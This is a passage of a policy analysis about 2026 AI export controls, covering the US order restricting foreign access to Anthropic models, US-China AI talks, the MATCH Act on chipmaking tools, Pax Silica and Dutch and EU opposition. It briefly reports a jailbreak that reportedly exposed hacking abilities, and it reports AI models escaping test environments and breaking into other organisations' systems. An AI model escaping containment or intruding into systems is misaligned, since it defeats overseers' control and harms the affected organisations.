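The best defence of the June order is that officials had to act quickly. If the jailbreak worked as Amazon's researchers reportedly believed, anyone with a Fable account could have used hacking abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to publish. The government can send a letter to one company much faster than it can issue a new regulation, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not prevent it from writing more precise rules later. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration's handling of AI, accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

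The refusal to exempt Britain also made some sense. A jailbreak works just as well from London, and an exemption would have left the models open to anyone who could pass as a British customer. But the same risks applied to American customers, whom the letter left free to use the models. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over what foreigners receive, so Lutnick may have used the quickest tool he had. That would make the order less insulting to allies than it looked.

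Critics object mainly to the lack of evidence. Anthropic complained that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Rasser adds that it remained unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the claims, or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer them. He also describes a feud that made the order look suspicious, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models. Rasser does not claim that the order was retaliation, but he argues that even a sound technical case needs a proper process, because otherwise a product can be shut down on the word of another company.

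Kerry focuses more on the allies. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance became public, and he recalls President Obama reassuring Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens. People in other countries took this to mean that it did apply to them. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry thinks the June order likewise "brands allies as adversaries" and will lead them to respond in kind. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, since the order lasted 18 days and the surveillance had been secret, but Kerry has seen distrust last long after its cause has ended.

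Chatham House makes the more practical objection that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of more powerful models, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about what those models can do.

The defence is fairly convincing for the first few days, when officials had reason to think a dangerous capability was loose and had little time to check. It is much weaker for the rest of June. By 26 June the government had found a way to trust certain organisations with Mythos 5, including companies that run critical infrastructure. Allied countries also have power grids and banks to defend, and officials could have included some of their operators.

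### The slowdown debate and the talks with China

Alarm continued after the models came back. Over the summer, AI models from several developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped their test environments or acted outside the limits of their tests, and some broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-September Amodei was calling on developers to pace their work on the most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes "new commitments" from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

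Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that his leadership and his power to regulate were protection enough. The disagreement is partly over whether the greatest danger comes from the models themselves or from China taking the lead, which would make slowing down look reckless. Trump was still essentially making the 2025 argument about rivalry with China, even though his administration was by then reviewing models before release.

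Trump then had to discuss the subject with Xi Jinping, who visited Washington in late September. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control". This did not match Trump's description of China's position.

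The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Trump and Xi had discussed AI at their May summit, and their officials held talks on it alongside trade negotiations shortly before the September visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Brookings calls an earlier attempt under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

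The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Bessent raised expectations for the next round in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. That would have been a substantial step, since governments at the Seoul summit had planned to share such methods mainly with friendly countries.

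The public results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November were less substantial. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision, but in AsiaOne's account of the interview he did not mention an exchange of testing methods. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

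The talks did not soften American chip policy. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. Bessent saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington was therefore willing to discuss shared dangers with China, but still saw chips mainly in terms of rivalry.

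### A shared fear and separate decisions

Governments can agree that an AI model is dangerous, for example because it can break into a bank's systems, and still make decisions about it separately. Making those decisions together requires each government to show the others its evidence, warn them before it acts, and give them some say over who may use the model.

By the summer of 2026, American officials were probably closer to the allied view of AI danger than at any time since the Seoul summit in 2024. The EU and Britain were already concerned about dangerous cyber abilities, and the United States now had a presidential order on the subject. But American officials made no joint decision with the allies about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The closest they came was Britain's request for an exemption, which the American officials refused.

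Greater fear of AI may even have made it harder to decide whether to share models with allies. Mythos can attack computer systems, but it can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. As it looked more capable, Washington had more reason to keep it at home, while allies had more need of it to protect themselves. Governments could easily agree at Bletchley that such models would be dangerous because no one had to give anything up, whereas in June 2026 Washington had a valuable model it could withhold.

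The American warning and the cut-off came almost together, so no one can tell whether the warning alone would have attracted allies. Kerry mentions that disrupted oil markets and "other slights" were already straining relations. Technical cooperation through the network of institutes continued. Rasser proposes a statutory American review agency that would work towards mutual recognition with allies, so that governments could accept one another's findings. If Washington tried that and allies still drifted away, it would be much stronger evidence that shared concern does not help.

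The June order probably matters more to chip controls for what it shows about how Washington makes decisions than for what it shows about Washington's fears. In the AI Action Plan, the White House had asked allies to commit to "all future controls". A Dutch or Japanese minister considering that request in the second half of 2026 could look at a recent American control that took effect within hours and treated Dutch and Japanese citizens the same as Chinese citizens.

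## Following Washington: threats, invitations and what allies signed

An ally follows Washington when it adopts or keeps a restriction because Washington asks for it, rewards it or threatens to impose it. A government that agrees with Washington may adopt the same restriction, but it would have wanted it anyway. The two are easier to tell apart when Washington changes its reasons, as it did in 2025, than when its position is steady.

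If an ally had restricted chipmaking tools because it shared an American worry about AI catastrophe, its support might have weakened once Washington talked only about China, since it would have had to decide whether it shared that worry too. An ally that had acted for a reward, such as lower tariffs, would not have cared much what Washington said about AI as long as the reward continued. An ally under threat would not have cared either, but it would have put off the decision, done as little as it could and tried to get the threat withdrawn.

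In practice these motives mix, and few governments admit to giving in to a threat. But in 2026 allies faced a fairly clear threat, the MATCH Act, and a fairly clear invitation, Pax Silica, so we can examine how they responded to each.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act is an attempt by members of Congress to make allied controls on chipmaking tools as strict as American ones. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on 13 April. Under the original House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the process would run like this:

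1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments list the tools it covers, and the factories in China and a few other countries.
2. From the first day, they ask every allied country that makes such tools to adopt the same limits. After 90 days they brief Congress on progress.
3. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all these countries have complied or name the ones that have not.
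4. For the countries they name, they must issue regulations that bring the tools under US law and block their sale to China.
5. If an ally complies later, officials may lift the US rules for its exports. If it then weakens its own controls, they must bring the US rules back.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The act would expire after five years.

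The word "must" in the fourth step matters because the AI Action Plan had already raised the possibility of using extraterritorial rules against allies but left the decision to officials. The MATCH Act would take most of that decision away from them, as the title of the Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* suggests.

American law would cover a foreign machine that contained any controlled American content or any chip presumed to be made with American technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already presumes that of every chip. Officials could instead restrict the American components that go into the machine. This would not depend on a Dutch company obeying American law, because the American supplier would have to stop delivering.

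The bill covers tools that China cannot yet make in large numbers at comparable quality. The original text would require officials to include cryogenic etching equipment, cobalt deposition equipment, tools for the vertical connections inside stacked chips, and all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Existing US rules distinguish between immersion machines by overlay, or alignment accuracy, which has let ASML keep selling some of them to China. The original bill would end that distinction.

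It would also restrict servicing, which it defines to include installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese factories bought years ago, because they need regular maintenance.

### How the bill changed on its way to the defence bill

Within three weeks, Baumgartner offered a milder substitute text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a meeting of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which advanced the bill on 22 April. By then the bill had 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

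In June Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Congress passes the defence bill every year, and it often includes measures that might not get a vote of their own.

| | Original, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for officials to list tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
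| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell listed tools to China | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

With the extension, allies would have had at most 240 days under the original text and 300 under the later versions. The committee substitute also referred to entries in the US control list instead of naming immersion machines and cryogenic etching tools. It ignored part of the technical threshold in one of those entries, so it may well have covered much the same lithography machines as the original.

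The June text contained two further concessions to allies. Officials would have to consult allied governments when choosing which tools to cover, and could tell Congress confidentially which countries had complied. Confidential reporting could help a government that fears Chinese retaliation, because the government could tighten its licensing without the United States announcing it.

The House passed its defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

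In early December, lawmakers were still trying to get the MATCH Act into the final bill, according to a Taiwanese press report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The report still gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, so the version that reaches a final vote could contain either the old deadline or the new one.

The proposed U.S. law affecting ASML may not reach a vote in 2026. On 8 December, the Dutch technology site IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad. He said it might have to wait until the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology, so his remarks cast more doubt on the proposal's timing and breadth than on whether the threat of restrictions will continue.

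The administration's attitude also makes the threat less certain. 葉 reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House described the bill as Congress's own initiative when the EU raised it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the United States used to update its chip controls every year but made no substantive change to them between December 2024 and the bill's introduction. On this account, Congress acted partly because the administration would not. An allied minister could therefore reasonably hope that the administration would be slow to apply a law it had not asked for, though the bill's deadlines would limit any delay.

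### The reasons its sponsors gave

AI appears once in the original bill, in the opening findings, where the sponsors wrote that applications like AI "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power". The other findings concern America's advantage in chip technology, gaps in the existing controls, and 15 Chinese companies that the sponsors considered important to China's fusion of civilian and military industry. The sponsors also wanted a "level global playing field". The bill thus combines the rivalry rationale with a commercial argument, and it contains nothing about AI that could cause mass harm no matter who built it.

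The sponsors' own statements are similar. In his office's release, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Baumgartner spoke of weapons systems, supply chains, American workers and "back doors" for the Chinese Communist Party. In the same release, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, hoped that the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing would happen in the United States and allied countries. The Democrat Josh Riley, in a statement from his own office, focused on factory jobs in upstate New York.

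The MATCH Act's two lead senators, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim, both described its aim as keeping adversaries from buying tools "that they cannot build themselves" (Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026; Office of Sen. Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Democrats in Congress were therefore making the same case as Republicans, and a change of majority would not by itself bring catastrophic risk back into the argument.

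Allies can share the military worry, but the commercial argument is harder to make abroad. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies the bill's main targets as ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. American firms do lose sales in etching and deposition to foreign competitors that face looser rules. In lithography, however, these three companies compete mainly with one another, so a ban on ASML's immersion machines would do little to help an American manufacturer. Although the request is to level the playing field, the Dutch would be giving up sales mostly for security.

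### What following would cost ASML

Chinese customers provide about 20 percent of ASML's revenue, according to both IO+ and 葉. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, 葉 reports. If China's share was still 20 percent in 2028, ASML would lose about half of its Chinese sales under the bill. The rest could continue because some older machines may fall outside the list and because the bill exempts foreign-owned factories that already operate in China.

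The other press estimate, in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), is larger, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk. That is much closer to a fifth of ASML's revenue than to a tenth, so it probably covers nearly all of the company's business in China and is best read as an upper limit. JPMorgan's figure looks like an estimate of the sales ASML would actually lose.

China's share also depends on the year and on which sales are counted, so reports that give different figures can all be correct. The figure of a fifth is a share of total net sales, which include servicing as well as machines. China's share of machine sales alone would be different, and so would its share in a year when Chinese factories were buying early to get ahead of new controls, as they did in the summer of 2023.

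The rules on servicing also affect the cost. Under the original text, ASML would have lost new sales to the covered Chinese factories and the income from maintaining machines already there. Under the June text, it could still apply for a licence to maintain those machines, but officials would have to certify to Congress that they review such applications under the same presumption of denial as sales.

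On sales alone, the threat gives the Dutch government no reason to follow, because waiting never comes out worse, however likely the bill is to pass. ASML loses roughly the same sales whether the government matches the American limits or refuses and Washington applies its own rules. If the government refuses and the bill fails, ASML keeps those sales. With $9 billion at stake and an even chance of the bill becoming law, waiting has an expected cost of $4.5 billion, while following costs the full $9 billion. Waiting might even raise sales for a time, since Chinese customers would probably buy early again.

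Allies have other reasons to follow Washington. A government that adopts its own control keeps the licensing decisions, as the Dutch did in September 2024 when they listed immersion machines that US rules already covered. It may also avoid a quarrel over tariffs, or share the worry about Chinese military use enough to accept the loss. But the Dutch can get most of these benefits by waiting until the American rule is nearly certain. The later drafts of the bill give them little incentive to move sooner, because those drafts forbid officials to use the extension to let an ally keep weaker controls. A long Dutch delay in late 2026, with the trade minister in Washington lobbying against the bill, is therefore what one would expect from a government that only half believes the threat. It is weak evidence of whether the Dutch care that Washington no longer talks about AI safety.

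### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, factories, energy and chips that AI depends on. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition of trusted partners meant to compete with China over those supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, connected it to the AI race in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash" and said America had to produce the best technology, make its systems "the global default" and secure the supply chains that both depend on.

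The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is milder. In it, the signatories call AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and say that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity. The second sentence of the complete version, in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence and goes straight from the first sentence to supply chains.

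By its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Pax Silica had grown to include the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Greece, Norway and Sweden, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). At the time, Washington was still barring citizens of all those countries from Anthropic's two most advanced models.

A separate summit statement on the opportunities of AI had 35 signatories. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, a few more than The National lists. Bean reports the main criticisms, that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

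The rewards for joining are uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids, worth up to $50 million each, for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent, and by mid-November it had found no confirmed winner for the cargo project. Even the whole fund would be small compared with what ASML could lose in China. If money attracted governments, it was probably the private and sovereign-wealth investment that the department hoped to bring in.

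### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 some of the members signed a second, more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's statement, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to the United States and nine other participants. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) names all ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

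No EU country is on the list. Japan and South Korea, which supply chipmaking tools and memory, signed, but the Netherlands did not. Its absence may mean little, since the occasion was a "Founders Retreat" and most European members had joined later. Still, the text lacks the signature of the government that licenses exports of the most important machines in the supply chain.

The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of assets. One is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage or too much economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups:

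- **Innovation policy:** rules that favour the development of new technology.
- **Adoption:** the use of advanced AI in important parts of the economy.
- **Supply chains:** cooperation at every stage of producing AI.
- **Safe harbours and hubs:** secure sites for industry and trade.
- **Security and resilience:** protection of the technology itself.

The last group could one day discuss export controls. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their national policies on sensitive technology and agreed on a common way of identifying it, though two governments could apply it in good faith and still disagree about whether an older immersion lithography machine counts as sensitive. They did not adopt a common control list or any binding limit on exports, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade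 restrictions.

Pax Silica has a friendlier membership than the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block additions to the control list, but it has no control list of its own. A government can sign it without restricting anything, so signing does not strictly count as following Washington. The signatures are good evidence that allies want to take part in Washington's discussions about chips, but weak evidence that they would give up sales.

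### Seoul's permissions and Tokyo's silence

South Korea has a more immediate reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment, and since October 2022 US rules have required permission for the tools that keep such plants up to date. Washington first gave them temporary permission, then made it open-ended in 2023. In August 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew it, effective at the end of the year. It then gave the companies approval for 2026 only.

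This arrangement is both a reward and a threat. Approval lets the companies keep their Chinese plants up to date, but if Washington refused, the plants would gradually fall behind as their tools aged. Because the approval is annual, Washington also has a regular occasion to ask for something, and the government in Seoul can see the connection even if U.S. officials don't mention export controls.

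The MATCH Act would only partly protect these plants. It exempts factories in China that exist when the bill becomes law, as long as a company from outside China and the other listed countries still owns and operates them. The exemption would not cover a new Korean plant or one that Samsung sold to a Chinese buyer. It also applies only to the act's own controls, so the companies would still need the permission they need now. South Korea could therefore accept the act more easily than the Netherlands could, but it would still depend on the Commerce Department.

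IO+ and 葉 both name three Japanese companies, Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, as exposed to the act. Both report objections from the Dutch government and the European Commission, but none from the Japanese government. Japan could have objected privately, so the lack of a reported objection does not show that it accepts the bill. The silence does fit Japan's behaviour in 2023, when its economy minister adopted controls close to the American ones while denying that Japan was following anyone. That denial would have been harder to make after a public argument with Washington.

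The bill's design could also suit Japan better than the Netherlands. Nikon and Canon compete with ASML, so Japan's obvious worry about tightening its own controls is that Dutch machines would replace Japanese ones. Under the bill, Washington would restrict machines from any supplier country that refused to tighten its controls, as well as American tools. Martin's research on sanctions suggests that this kind of assurance matters a good deal. But the assurance depends on the bill passing, which looked less likely in December than it had in the summer.

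### Whether any of it depended on safety language

Baumgartner changed much of the MATCH Act between drafts. He gave allies more time, softened the rules on licences and servicing, promised consultation and allowed for confidentiality, but he kept the sentence about AI transforming military affairs word for word. Adding a warning about catastrophic AI would have been the easiest concession to offer the Dutch or the Japanese, since it would have cost American companies nothing. Either he did not think of it or he did not expect it to win them over.

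The members of Pax Silica also vary widely in their involvement in AI safety. They include the EU, which has the strictest law on catastrophic AI risk, and Britain, which runs one of the largest testing programmes, but also Qatar, Kazakhstan and others that have played little part in the safety debate. They all joined an initiative built around prosperity and secure supply chains. The word "trustworthy" is about as close as its founding declaration comes to the language of Bletchley, and the United States had declined to sign the Paris statement even though it used the same word.

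European governments had a simpler reason to join in June 2026 than Washington's renewed warnings about AI. They had just seen how quickly Washington could cut them off from American AI, and membership offered them a place, however modest, in the discussions about who would get it. The warnings might also have brought them in, since the timing fits. But the founding text dates from December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and nobody seems to have added a warning to it for the new members.

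## Disengaging: refusing new controls and dropping old ones

On a trip to Washington in June 2026, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica and lobbied against the MATCH Act. An ally can join one American initiative and resist another, so it helps to think of disengagement as a scale. At the mild end, a government refuses to add restrictions. Further along, it relaxes existing ones by repealing them or granting licences more freely. At the far end, it builds supply chains that US rules cannot reach. By December 2026 the Dutch were publicly refusing new restrictions, with European support. There was no known repeal, and the efforts to build around American technology still depended heavily on American chips.

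### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch cabinet put its objections in writing on 12 May, less than six weeks after the bill was introduced, when Sjoerdsma answered a member of parliament's questions (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026). He wrote that the cabinet opposed the bill's reach beyond US borders because each country is responsible for its own export-control law. He added that broad measures could cut chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade less predictable. The prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma had already told the Americans this during the Dutch royal couple's visit to the United States.

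Sjoerdsma also wrote that the Netherlands shared its partners' general worry about uncontrolled exports of chip technology. Like Schreinemacher in 2023, he called the Dutch approach "surgical" and country-neutral, and he said that EU law required case-by-case review. The MATCH Act's presumption of denial is nearly the opposite of such review. A Dutch minister willing to follow the American rule could refuse every Chinese application individually, but could not easily write the rule into Dutch law.

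In June he met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress. He complained that under the bill Washington "might take control over some of these decisions" (Sterling and Alper, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). He has also said that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026).

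A week before the meeting, Lutnick had accused ASML of getting around the existing restrictions, saying one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied. His order barring foreigners from Anthropic's two models was also still in force. Sjoerdsma had good reason to complain about the order too, but according to both accounts he spoke only about export decisions and the Dutch economy.

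The bill gained support in the autumn for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the think tank CEPA, that the bill looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that press reports had linked Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 18 November the Dutch foreign ministry responded to the bill's revival by calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

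Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also called the issue a matter of national interest (ANP, 2026, *Kabinet over Match Act*). The fullest account of his plans is in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper that had an interest in playing up the quarrel but attributes the details to Reuters. It reports that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed anyway, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures.

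Asking Washington not to enforce the law has some chance of success, since the administration had not asked for it. Reiners expects the White House to have some discretion over enforcement, and Trump wanted good relations with Xi. But ASML would then depend on this administration and the next continuing to choose not to enforce the law.

In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress about the MATCH Act. The letter warned that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, as summarised in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The cabinet then announced its own letter. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the rules and agreements already in place, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He said Europe should be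 able to decide its own economic future.

### What the EU could do in return

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", and the EU said it shared the American goal, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

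Šefčovič also defended the EU's controls as effective, with "no leakage", meaning that no controlled machines reach buyers who should not have them, as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported. He could be right and still not satisfy Congress, because apart from Lutnick's disputed accusation, the American complaint is mostly about machines that European companies may sell legally. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

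He did not say what the EU would do if talks failed. In June a member of parliament had asked Sjoerdsma whether any Dutch or European instrument could protect companies. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) says EU law has ways to soften other countries' extraterritorial rules, but names none and declines to speculate about using one. Two EU laws are the obvious candidates.

The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely, because it threatens a trade restriction unless the Netherlands adopts a particular control. The Commission normally takes up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have about two months to decide whether it amounts to coercion. The EU must also try to negotiate,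 and if that fails, it can raise tariffs or restrict access to public contracts, services and investment.

A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands and its five supporters make up six states and about 45 percent of the population. More governments might join, but some would worry about a trade war with Washington over a Dutch company. Even a successful vote would not protect ASML, since the anti-coercion instrument works only by making the American policy more expensive for the United States.

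The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so the Commission would first have to add the new chip rules. Even then, companies might comply with the American rules. When Washington restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the EU updated the annex, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing American business more than breaking the statute.

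ASML would be in a harder position than most companies because its machines contain American parts. The EU could forbid ASML to obey Washington, but it could not make an American supplier deliver. Sjoerdsma's June answers describe a similar Chinese decree, which allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial rules. ASML might therefore break American rules by repairing a machine in China and Chinese rules by refusing to. European countermeasures are probably more useful as a warning to Congress before it votes than as a remedy afterwards.

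### Existing controls stayed in place

The Netherlands objected most loudly to new controls but had not dropped its old ones by December 2026. Jetten's case against the bill depended on those old controls, which he argued made it unnecessary. Nothing suggests that Japan, Germany or South Korea repealed a chip control after February 2025, though a small change to a Japanese or Korean control list would attract less attention abroad.

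The Dutch controls were still intact nearly two years after the Paris summit. This is weak evidence against the idea that they depended on a shared fear of AI catastrophe, because the Dutch would have gained little by repealing them. For the older immersion machines, repeal would only have meant that ASML had to apply to Washington for its licences again.

A government could quietly relax its controls by approving more export applications without changing its control list, and few outsiders would notice. China's share of ASML's revenue is expected to fall from 33 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, which suggests this isn't happening. But that is only weak evidence, because booming demand elsewhere also lowers China's share.

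One diplomatic hint of a softer line came on 25 November, the day before Sjoerdsma's speech to parliament. According to Ma, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint declaration reaffirming the importance of their dialogue on export controls. A government might use such a dialogue as a first step toward looser licensing, or only to avoid Chinese retaliation.

### Independent AI on American chips

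The June cut-off gave allied leaders a reason to want their own AI, as Carney and Virkkunen both said at the time. But much of what they could build on predates the cut-off, and most of it relies on American designs.

- **Europe.** At the Paris summit in February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", data centres meant to hold about 100,000 advanced chips each. Jupiter, a German supercomputer that opened later that year, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors.
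- **Canada.** The government set aside about C$2 billion for domestic computing in 2024. Canada has no large maker of AI chips to spend it on.
- **Japan.** The planned successor to Fugaku, the national supercomputer, will combine Fujitsu's processors with Nvidia's. Rapidus, a state-backed company, aims to make advanced chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM.

These projects would protect allies against some American measures better than others. The June order cut off hosted models, so it would not have affected a European hospital running a European model, or a downloaded Chinese one, on a computer in Frankfurt. Washington could still block the sale of new chips for that computer. This would also apply to chips made by Rapidus, since the US presumption about American equipment would cover them.

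Independence of this kind may therefore lead allies to buy more American chips for some years. Reiners expects Europeans to "keep buying Nvidia chips" whatever happens in Washington. The allies have started to reduce their dependence on American models but have done little to reduce their dependence on American hardware.

These governments want more computing power under their own control, mostly for economic reasons and to avoid another cut-off. A government that mainly feared powerful AI in anyone's hands would have less reason to build data centres on this scale.

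### American chip sales to China

The United States relaxed its chip controls more clearly than any other government after February 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits on exports to China, but it relented that summer. In May it announced it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

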